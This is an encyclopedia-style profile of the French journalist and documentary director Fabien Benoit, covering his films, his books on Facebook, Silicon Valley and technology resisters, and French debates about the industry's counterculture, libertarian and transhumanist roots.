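# Fabien Benoit: a French journalist's work on Silicon Valley and technology

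## Training, early journalism and the route to Silicon Valley

Fabien Benoit is a French journalist and documentary film director. He wrote *The Valley, une histoire politique de la Silicon Valley* ("a political history of Silicon Valley"), published in 2019. His author page at the French national library (BnF) lists one earlier book, *Facebook* (2013). The blog Startup Book discusses a book by other writers that refers to *The Valley* when discussing technology entrepreneurs' beliefs, though the blogger did not know Benoit's work.

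### Some terms

Silicon Valley is the region south of San Francisco where many large American technology companies and their investors have their offices. Most of it is in Santa Clara County, which The New York Review of Books calls the wealthiest part of California. People also use the name for the American technology industry as a whole.

Libertarians put individual liberty and property first and believe the state should do very little. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanism as a recent and mainly American set of ideals. Its proponents hold that our species has not reached its final form, and they expect accelerating progress in nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to produce an enhanced successor. The encyclopedia links the movement's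 growing reach to the rise of Silicon Valley in this century. Some people hold both views, but neither requires the other, and a transhumanist might well want the state to pay for the research.

In *Les larmes amères de la Silicon Valley*, Fred Turner argues that New Communalism, a strand of the counterculture (the American youth and protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s), is still present in Silicon Valley, although an outside visitor would hardly notice at first. The New Communalists hoped to replace bureaucracy, law and the state itself with "consciousness", a shared state of mind that would let citizens seek the common good without debating it. They meant to reach it with the mind-altering technologies of the day, including heavily amplified rock music and LSD. If Turner is right, the hope that a tool can replace politics came to Silicon Valley from the communes.

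The importance of the counterculture is disputed. The book discussed on Startup Book dates the region's economic power and culture of technical innovation to well before the hippies, and argues that government contracts and surplus capital probably matter as much as utopian ideas. This view is at least partly compatible with Turner's, because contracts and capital could explain why the industry grew up there, while the communes could still have shaped what people in it came to believe.

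### Training and films

Benoit studied politics, journalism and film. The fullest account of his training is a short biography in *Seeking the sound of tomorrow*, a page by the French production company a_BAHN about a series he directed. It lists degrees from Sciences Po, the French school of political science, and the CUEJ, the journalism school in Strasbourg. It also lists a master's on documentary and "the writing of contemporary worlds" from the film faculty of the university Paris VII. The biography gives no dates for these qualifications and names no staff job.

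Most of the early work that a_BAHN lists is for the screen. Benoit wrote and directed two documentaries for the production company Doc en Stock and for Arte, the Franco-German public broadcaster: *Obama, the American friend ?* and *Hackers: no god nor master*. He was also assistant director on several films, including Antoine Vitkine's *Gaddafi, our best enemy*, for the French public channel France 5.

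The hackers film is the earliest sign of Benoit's interest in the internet. It is probably one part of *Hackers, les nouveaux maitres du monde* ("Hackers, the new masters of the world"), an Arte programme of 1 hour 48 minutes that a film database dates to 9 June 2011. The evidence for the match is the broadcaster and the title of one of the programme's two parts, "Neither gods nor masters". The other part, on cyberwar, presents hackers from the perspective of governments, which fear for their security and try to recruit people who can attack or defend a network. "Neither gods nor masters" is about the hackers themselves, and its synopsis opens with the question of what the internet would be without them. Its title plays on *ni dieu ni maître*, an old anarchist slogan. The title is weak evidence of the film's argument, but it suggests a similarity between the hackers and the New Communalists,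 who wished to do without the state.

Benoit's next dated film is *No es una crisis* ("It is not a crisis"), a 2013 web documentary about Madrid during Spain's economic crisis. The film's entry in the WeTrakr database lists Julien Malassigné as co-director. The synopsis presents Spain as the site of a double experiment, in economic liberalism (in the European sense of free markets and a smaller role for the state) and in new social, economic and political practices that citizens had started themselves. Users explore both online through three hours of material.

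A second database entry for *No es una crisis* lists a release date of 2 October 2013, La société des Apaches as the production company, and a budget of $12,000, which would be very small for a work of that length. The entry wrongly lists English as the original language of the film, which is in French and Spanish, so the budget may also be wrong.

Fabien Benoit is a common name in France, but the same man wrote *Facebook* and *The Valley* and directed the Madrid film. The BnF describes the books' author as a documentary director and journalist, and connects him with Malassigné and with subject headings on economic and social conditions in Spain since 2008.

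### Writing about technology

The only print outlet listed in a_BAHN's biography of Benoit is *Usbek & Rica*, a French quarterly about the future whose slogan the company translates as "Telling the present, explore the future." Benoit contributed to the magazine, but the biography does not list his articles or give a start date.

Benoit's first book came out in March 2013. BnF lists it as *Facebook*, while a_BAHN calls it an essay and gives the title in English as *Facebook, explained to the old folks*. Judging by the longer title, the book was for older readers who had heard a good deal about the social network and perhaps did not use it. Neither source describes the contents or indicates what Benoit thought of the company, and it would be a mistake to assume that the book shares the politics of his 2019 one.

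Benoit returned to the internet as a subject in 2016 with *Dig It!*, a documentary web series of sixteen six-minute episodes. He directed the series and co-wrote it with Sidonie Garnier, Jeanne Thibord and François Le Gall, who also produced it. Arte Creative broadcast it in French and English. It is about "diggers", the bloggers, DJs, producers and musicians who hunt for music and pass it on. According to a_BAHN's synopsis, these enthusiasts and the rise of the internet made music travel faster than ever, and styles from distant places began to mix. The examples include Japanese funk and electro-chaabi, dance music from the suburbs of Cairo.

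This producer's synopsis gives a cheerful picture of what the internet does to culture, but it was written to attract an audience, so it doesn't reliably show whether Benoit had doubts.

How Benoit came to write a political history of Silicon Valley is less clear. The a_BAHN biography stops before *The Valley*, and BnF gives only the book's title and year, so neither explains what prompted the book or describes his trips and interviews. His earlier films and web series are mostly about people who act outside large institutions, such as hackers, citizens in Madrid and music collectors. The *Facebook* essay is an exception because it is about a single powerful company based in Silicon Valley. It came six years before *The Valley*.

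## "The Valley" (2019): argument and reception

Les Arènes published *The Valley* in 2019. Neither the French national library nor the Startup Book blog describes how Benoit treats Stanford, the army, investors, libertarians or transhumanists, or how much he relied on interviews versus earlier histories.

The blogger knows of the book from an anthology, *Au-delà de l'idéologie de la Silicon Valley* ("Beyond the ideology of Silicon Valley") (Cellard, Heuguet and colleagues, 2024). It collects six articles on the ideas behind the industry, with a long introduction by the editors, Loup Cellard and Guillaume Heuguet. They cite *The Valley* on entrepreneurs' beliefs, so they evidently saw it as a book about ideology, but the blogger does not report whether they agreed with it.

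One sentence in that introduction could easily be attributed to Benoit by mistake, because the blogger raises it straight after mentioning him. But the blogger cites the anthology for it, and nothing connects it to *The Valley*. In the sentence, on page 19, the editors write that Stanford does not claim intellectual property rights over patents developed there. The blogger thinks this is wrong, and notes in another post that Stanford held around 2% of Google when the company began. Stanford would have been less likely to get such a stake if it had no claim on its researchers' inventions.

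*La nouvelle bourgeoisie issue de la Silicon Valley* ("The new bourgeoisie from Silicon Valley") (Smyrnaios, 2022) covers the history and politics of the same industry, but none of its 35 footnotes cites Benoit. This is weak evidence about the book's standing, since a dozen-page article cannot cite everything.

French books and articles on Silicon Valley repeatedly discuss how much the industry owes to the counterculture and how many people in it are libertarians. Most of the evidence on both questions dates from 2019 or later, so Benoit could not have used much of it.

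### How much the industry owes to the counterculture

Nikos Smyrnaios, a media researcher at the University of Toulouse, gives a careful version of the familiar story in which hippies, hackers and freedom-loving students converted to capitalism and built an industry. He starts from Fred Turner's history of Stewart Brand, who carried ideas between hippies, business people and computer engineers. Turner argues that the counterculture made business, as well as technology, a respectable substitute for politics. In a 1996 article, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the resulting mixture of hippie freedom and entrepreneurial zeal the "Californian ideology."

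Smyrnaios explains why hippie ideas appealed to businesses using a distinction from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello. People who make an "artistic" critique of capitalism demand freedom, autonomy and authenticity, while those who make a "social" critique demand solidarity, economic security and equality. The hippies mostly made the artistic critique, which employers can largely satisfy without raising pay. From the late 1970s, companies reorganised themselves as networks, ran work as a series of projects and hired freelancers as needed, which gave workers some autonomy but often made them less secure. Smyrnaios sees the spread of Uber-style work as the end point of this process.

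Smyrnaios sees the counterculture as one of several influences on the industry's ideology. In the 1970s the sociologist Daniel Bell argued that advanced economies were becoming "post-industrial", with information technology as the main source of innovation. Alvin Toffler and other popular futurologists then recast politics as a conflict between the forces of progress (entrepreneurs, engineers and scientists) and the forces of inertia (unions, old parties and the state). The counterculture supplied an early layer of the ideology, and later layers included engineers' faith in technical solutions, the inclusive values of social democracy and a free-market view of the economy.

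Cellard and colleagues think the hippie story has drawn attention away from other causes. Besides the government contracts and surplus capital that the editors mention in their introduction, the contributors examine venture capital (money invested in young companies in exchange for shares), the reactionary views of some investors, and religious and colonial influences. Turner himself wrote the chapter on the links between prototyping and Protestant puritanism. His inclusion suggests that the disagreement is about how much the hippies mattered, and no contributor denies that they played a part, as far as the blogger's summary shows.

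The blogger agrees that the region's technical culture is older than the counterculture, and cites Hewlett-Packard and Fred Terman, the Stanford engineer who encouraged local electronics firms. But they think the opposition between the two cultures is too neat, because "hippies like Wozniak and engineers like Noyce" often worked together with great respect. Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple, and Robert Noyce co-founded the chip maker Intel.

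The historian Sylvie Laurent rejects the hippie story in *La Contre-révolution californienne* ("The Californian counter-revolution"), a 72-page book from 2025. She begins with Ridley Scott's 1984 television advertisement for Apple's Macintosh, in which rows of shaven-headed men in grey stare at a dictator on a screen until a woman in running clothes throws a hammer through it. Laurent regards the advertisement as the founding myth of the new technologies, in which the computer is an act of rebellion. She thinks commentators who ask why the industry suddenly "turned right" in the 2020s still believe this myth. In her view, they look for a betrayal, or for something odd in the characters of Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, when they should look at the industry's origins.

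Laurent describes a conservative California. Stanford was long a centre of race science, has never loosened its ties with the army, and has the Hoover Institution, a powerful conservative think tank, on its campus. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, produced a New Right in the 1960s. Ayn Rand, the novelist whose books helped to found modern American libertarianism, also lived in the state. Laurent adds that Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, voted heavily for Ronald Reagan in 1980 and 1984. She suggests that Reagan and the computer industry both wanted to free the economy from restraints and restore the individual's sovereignty, and that the industry gave Reagan's programme its utopian side.

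The facts about Stanford are much stronger than the rest of this evidence because the university trained many of the engineers and dealt with the military. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, as Laurent herself says, so his majority in Santa Clara County does little to distinguish it from most of the country. Orange County is hundreds of miles south of Silicon Valley. The Claremont Institute and the Ayn Rand Institute, which she also mentions, date from 1979 and the mid-1980s, too late to explain how the industry began.

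The dates also pose a problem. According to the bookseller Readzis' description of *La contre-révolution californienne*, Reagan's political project began to shape Silicon Valley in the 1960s, and the industry came from that project, not from the counterculture. But Reagan became governor of California only in 1967, so if the hippies came too late to have created the region's economic power, he did too. Laurent could reply, correctly, that Stanford's conservatism is much older than Reagan, but then the counter-revolution in her title no longer explains the industry's origins.

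Laurent may also have the counterculture slightly wrong. Her picture of the legend groups together hippies, pacifists, dishevelled students and communal ideals. In the interview *Don't Be Evil* (2017), Turner insists that there were two countercultures. The New Left "did politics to change politics" and cared deeply about institutions. The industry's faith in technology comes from the communalists, who had hoped to do without bureaucracy and the state. Reagan also campaigned against the state, though for very different reasons. An engineer who had adopted the communalists' dislike of government in 1970 could easily have agreed with much of Reagan's message in 1980. So Turner and Laurent could both be right about a large part of the story, and her best evidence about Stanford and the army fits his account of what people later believed.

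### How common libertarian views are

French has two words where English usually has one: *libertaire*, which is close to "anarchist" and belongs, if anywhere, on the left, and *libertarien*, which means "libertarian" in the English sense. Smyrnaios uses the first for the spirit of the hippies and the second for the industry's economic views. In translation, readers can easily mistake evidence that the hippies were *libertaires* for evidence that today's founders are *libertariens*, which needs separate support.

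The most useful figures come from a survey by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, which Smyrnaios summarises. They questioned 691 founders and chief executives of American technology companies that had each raised more than $1 million in venture capital and had 100 employees on average. In the 2016 presidential election 75.2% had voted for Hillary Clinton and 8.8% for Donald Trump. Their views on policy were an unusual mixture:

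| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| For same-sex marriage | 96% |
| For free-trade agreements | 87% |
| For gun control | 82% |
| Government should make it easier to dismiss workers | 82% |
| Would like unions to have less influence | 74% |
| Government should not regulate Uber and Lyft like taxis | 70% |

The answers on unions, dismissals and taxis are ones a libertarian would give, but support for gun control is not, since it has the state restrict what people may own. If a strict libertarian must oppose gun control, at most 18% of the respondents could qualify, and the true share is probably lower because people also oppose it for other reasons. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 64% wanted both gun control and easier dismissals. Smyrnaios adds that these entrepreneurs do not object to redistribution in principle. They distrust the state as bureaucratic and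 inefficient, as do many people who are not libertarians.

The survey covers the heads of fairly small companies and might miss the billionaires, so Smyrnaios turns to two other studies for them. Hilke Brockmann and colleagues analysed the public statements of the 100 richest people in technology, together with material from their foundations, and found them more egalitarian and progressive than older business elites, and strongly attached to merit. Public statements are a poor guide to private beliefs, especially when a foundation's press office helps write them. Darren Halpin and Anthony Nownes instead examined donations by senior managers of the 175 largest Silicon Valley companies in 2015 and 2016, and found that most of those who gave to political organisations gave to the Democrats.

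Smyrnaios points out that the money mostly went to the party's right wing, and that many of the donors worked against Bernie Sanders in 2020. The progressive causes they support tend to require little sacrifice from them or to benefit them, as easier immigration benefits a company that needs engineers. This criticism seems fair, but it describes rich liberals who look after their own interests and doesn't support the idea that the donors are libertarians.

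A 2024 post on the blog Startup Book reaches a similar view from personal experience. The blogger remembers few left-wing people at Stanford or in technology companies, and describes a strong individualist, "even anarchist" streak among both Republicans and Democrats, but doubts that libertarians are numerous. The semiconductor entrepreneurs of Noyce's generation were mostly moderate Republicans, and they dealt with Washington mainly to ask for protection from Japanese competition, which runs against libertarian principles. The blogger also recalls that companies from Intel to Google were terrified of unions, which agrees with the survey. The blogger acknowledges that these are personal impressions.

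In an interview with CNRS Le Journal, *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, Olivier Alexandre, a sociologist at the French research organisation CNRS, explains that he set out to study Netflix but could not get far enough inside the company. Along the way he found that nobody had written a general sociology of Silicon Valley, so he decided to write one. In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk et les autres*, a review of the resulting book, the anthropologist Marc Abélès (2023) dates the observations and interviews to between 2015 and 2022, so Benoit's book came out in the middle of Alexandre's fieldwork.

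In Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025), Alexandre describes a line of reactionary conservatives that goes back to the origins of Stanford, with Thiel, Musk and the investor David Sacks as its distant heirs. They believe that affirmative action and the attention given to minorities are dragging the country towards mediocrity. He calls this line "minoritaire mais influente", a minority but an influential one. His history is close to Laurent's, but she treats the conservatives as the root of the whole industry rather than one strand of it.

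The phrase refers to reactionaries, so it should not be quoted as an estimate of the number of libertarians. Alexandre discusses libertarians separately and gives no number. He says their opinions vary widely, and that people in Silicon Valley are naturally drawn to the idea of the company as the basic political unit, which outside bodies such as states, unions and small shareholders should not be able to dictate to. This is an odd kind of libertarianism, because libertarians usually start from the individual and private property, and small shareholders are among the company's owners. The view Alexandre describes sounds more like a founder's wish to run the company without interference.

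His figures for the 2024 election are also evidence against a mass conversion. Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9% in 2016 to 16%, and it was no higher than 25% in any of the three counties of Silicon Valley. Even among technology billionaires, more backed Kamala Harris than Trump. Those who backed Trump often had practical reasons, because the Biden administration had planned to tax unrealised capital gains, regulate cryptocurrencies strictly and impose social and environmental standards on venture capital. Alexandre thinks many of them backed him more to keep Harris out than out of conviction.

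Counting people may be the wrong way to measure a political current, though. Alexandre cites a report that Musk spent more than $250 million on the election, about five times what Bill Gates is thought to have given Harris. Musk also owned X. Journalists who write about libertarians in the industry tend to mean this sort of power. Atlantico's *Comment une poignée de milliardaires rêvant d'abolir l'État* (2026), an article on Christophe Bourseiller's book *La saga des libertariens*, describes a small group, "a handful" of billionaires, and discusses how they imposed their ideas on Silicon Valley and the White House.

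Other French writers see Silicon Valley's libertarian current as older and broader. Stephanie Lamy, in *Le technomasculinisme comme moteur du néo-impérialisme*, writes that libertarian idealism has influenced Silicon Valley since its early years. She cites Steve Jobs and Bill Gates as figures of that first phase and describes them as individualist entrepreneurs who wanted to solve social problems. That description may well be right, but it does not make them libertarians.

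Her argument is stronger on seasteading, the attempt to build floating cities beyond the reach of existing governments. Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer, and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from Thiel. In 2017 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the government of French Polynesia for a prototype, a semi-autonomous zone on floating platforms with its own cryptocurrency. Local politicians objected, cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, and the promoters gave up. Lamy notes that other such projects ended up depending on taxpayer-funded rescue services. Seasteading does show that some people in the industry held libertarian beliefs firmly enough to spend money on them, though they were few and needed a government's permission to begin.

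The blogger's doubt about the number of libertarians seems justified if the word is used strictly. Hostility to unions and regulation is far more common, and a writer who calls that libertarian will find it nearly everywhere in the industry. The first thing to check in *The Valley* is therefore whether Benoit used the word strictly or loosely.

### Transhumanism

There is less evidence on transhumanism. None of the survey results that Smyrnaios reports concern ageing, human enhancement or the future of the species, so they cannot show how many founders want to overcome human biology. French commentators nonetheless treat it as a typical Silicon Valley belief. In La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), Henri Verdier remarks that the American government's new security strategy, with its concern about Europe's moral decline, is a long way from "the transhumanism of Silicon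 Valley", a phrase he uses as if everyone knew what it meant.

Le Monde's interviewer asked Alexandre whether the individualism and near-transhumanism of figures like Musk might offend the conservative Christians in Trump's coalition. Alexandre agreed that it might, but his example was a dispute about immigration and jobs. In late 2024, the appointment of Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born engineer, as a White House adviser on artificial intelligence led to a quarrel in which Trump's supporters also attacked visas for skilled immigrants. If transhumanism had already divided the coalition, it is surprising that Alexandre did not mention it.

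Dave Karpf's chapter in the anthology, which Startup Book summarises, comes closest to an argument on the subject. It criticises longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future matter as much as those of people alive now. Karpf objects that longtermists treat today's humans as mere precursors of a post-human population spread across space, and so rank economic growth and the prevention of extinction above curing cancer or preventing malaria. He says this too easily excuses cruelty. A longtermist could answer that present people still matter when future people count equally, and that preventing a deadly pandemic helps both. A longtermist also doesn't have to want future people to be post-human. The blogger found the chapter fascinating, but hoped that few people hold such ideas, and guessed that those who do are a minority, "perhaps tiny", and far too visible.

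## Work and public appearances since 2020

Benoit wrote his next book after *The Valley*, *Techno-luttes* ("Tech struggles"), with Nicolas Celnik, a freelance journalist who covers political ecology for the ideas pages of the newspaper *Libération*. Seuil published it in 2022, with a subtitle that translates as "an investigation into those who resist technology". BnF's page about Benoit does not list the book, but the page must be incomplete, because the author note for *Techno-luttes* credits the same man with *The Valley* and the 2013 book on Facebook.

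The note comes from *Parutions récentes* (Drouillat, 2022), a list of new books in the journal *Interfaces numériques*. The entry also has a summary of *Techno-luttes* that reads like publisher's copy. It opens with the question of whether readers are fed up with being filmed and policed everywhere. The summary is probably reliable about the book's subject, but much less so about its quality.

### The people in *Techno-luttes*

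Benoit and Celnik wrote about people who oppose 5G networks, surveillance technology, the computerisation of schools and "high-tech" farming. According to the summary, this opposition was growing while digitisation seemed inevitable and the Covid pandemic had sped it up. The opponents also question the usual history of progress, which they think the victors wrote.

The summary calls these people "new ecologists". They believe the spread of technology is inseparable from capitalism and productivism, the pursuit of ever greater output. They imagine a new kind of social movement and do not rule out sabotage. Drouillat names no person, place or campaign, so it is unclear whom the authors met or whether any of the opponents got what they wanted.

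The opponents' reasons are much broader than their targets. Someone can object to a camera in their street without having any view on capitalism and be satisfied if the town removes it, while someone who thinks technology and capitalism are inseparable would see that as a very small victory. Both probably attend the same protests, but the summary describes only the second kind of opponent.

Another book on Drouillat's list, Laurent Boyer's *Socrate à Santorin*, has a more concrete example of opposition in schools. Santorin is software that requires French teachers to mark baccalaureate papers on screen. Many teachers, especially in philosophy, think it dehumanises their profession because it makes them think about their work in terms of management rather than teaching. There is no evidence that Benoit and Celnik discuss Santorin.

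Like Benoit and Celnik, Yves Marry and Florent Souillot link technology to ecology. In *La Guerre de l'attention* ("The war for attention"), also from 2022, they treat disconnecting from screens as a pillar of the ecological transition and hope for a society that gives up economic growth.

### Technocriticism

The French word for this current is *technocritique*, or technocriticism. It refers to writing and activism that question whether people should adopt a technology and who gets to decide. The historian François Jarrige's 2014 book *Technocritiques* covers more than two centuries of opposition to machines and, later, to science-based technologies. The title of a review in Contretemps, *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?* ("At your orders, General Ludd?"), refers to the legendary leader of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

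La Vie des idées (2016), in its review of Jarrige's book, explains machine-breaking as resistance to industrialists who wanted to discipline workers, rather than the simple fear of anything new that people often imagine. From the middle of the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, belief in inevitable progress became almost religious outside reactionary and traditionalist circles. Workers gradually stopped rejecting the machines that destroyed their jobs and instead demanded better working conditions. Trade unions were decisive in this change because they steered the conflict towards compensation.

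Compensation makes more sense for someone who has lost wages than for the opponents in *Techno-luttes*. A person who dislikes being watched would still be watched after being paid, and a bonus for each paper marked on screen would not resolve the philosophy teachers' complaint. This may be why such opponents prefer to refuse a technology outright. But refusal also disadvantages people who want the technology, such as residents who wanted a 5G mast that their town blocked.

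No review of *Techno-luttes* has come to light. The most relevant criticism is of the current as a whole and comes from a sympathiser, Irénée Régnauld, a sociologist who co-founded the technocritical association Le Mouton numérique ("The digital sheep") and now studies how software developers relate to AI. Régnauld's *La sommation technologique* (roughly, "The technological summons"), published in 2026, is a short political map of French technology. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, reads it as rejecting simplistic positions on the right and the left, which offer people a choice between merging with technology and burning it all. Guillaud describes the enthusiasts as ordinary capitalists who have become more radical, and thinks the opponents have drifted into moralism. On this reading, both positions leave people powerless, and the alternative is democratic and "situated"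 criticism of technology, where "situated" presumably means tied to particular technologies and the people who live with them.

Some of the people in *Techno-luttes* fight one system in one school or on one farm, which is already close to what Guillaud recommends. Others oppose the "technologisation" of the world in general, and they are more open to the charge of moralism because it is hard to see what decision would satisfy them, or who would make it.

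Sabotage is the hardest case for anyone who wants democratic control of technology. Régnauld had earlier written a book with Yaël Benayoun, *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technology everywhere, democracy nowhere"), which argues that everyone should have a say in technological choices. A saboteur makes the choice for everyone else, as technology companies are usually accused of doing. The saboteur could answer that nobody held a vote before the cameras went up, but that is a good argument for holding a vote and a weaker one for breaking the cameras, particularly if most residents would have voted for them.

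It is not clear where Benoit and Celnik stand on this. The summary is friendly to the opponents and describes their movement as a crucial part of ecology, but reporters can write sympathetically about people who would consider sabotage without recommending it themselves. Drouillat does not report what Benoit and Celnik conclude about democratic control.

The dispute over Régnauld's book continued in late 2026. On 29 October, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) published *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* in *Terrestres*, a critical reading of what Régnauld calls a criticism "internal to technocriticism". The journal lists technocriticism among its main topics, next to climate, feminism and degrowth, so at least some French ecologists do treat the criticism of technology as part of their movement, as the summary of *Techno-luttes* claims.

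### Other work, and statements on AI and American politics

The 2022 author note, which is also the latest dated evidence of Benoit's profession, describes him as a journalist who makes documentary films for Arte, a broadcaster he had worked with since at least the hackers film. It lists no film from 2020 or later, and no article, broadcast, talk or debate of his from those years has been found. He may well have produced a good deal, since book lists and library catalogues are poor records of journalism and public speaking.

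Benoit is not known to have commented on artificial intelligence, its risks or its regulation, or on technology executives' support for Donald Trump. His books do not establish his views on these subjects, because *The Valley* came out five years before the 2024 election and the views on surveillance in the summary of *Techno-luttes* are those of the people he and Celnik investigated.
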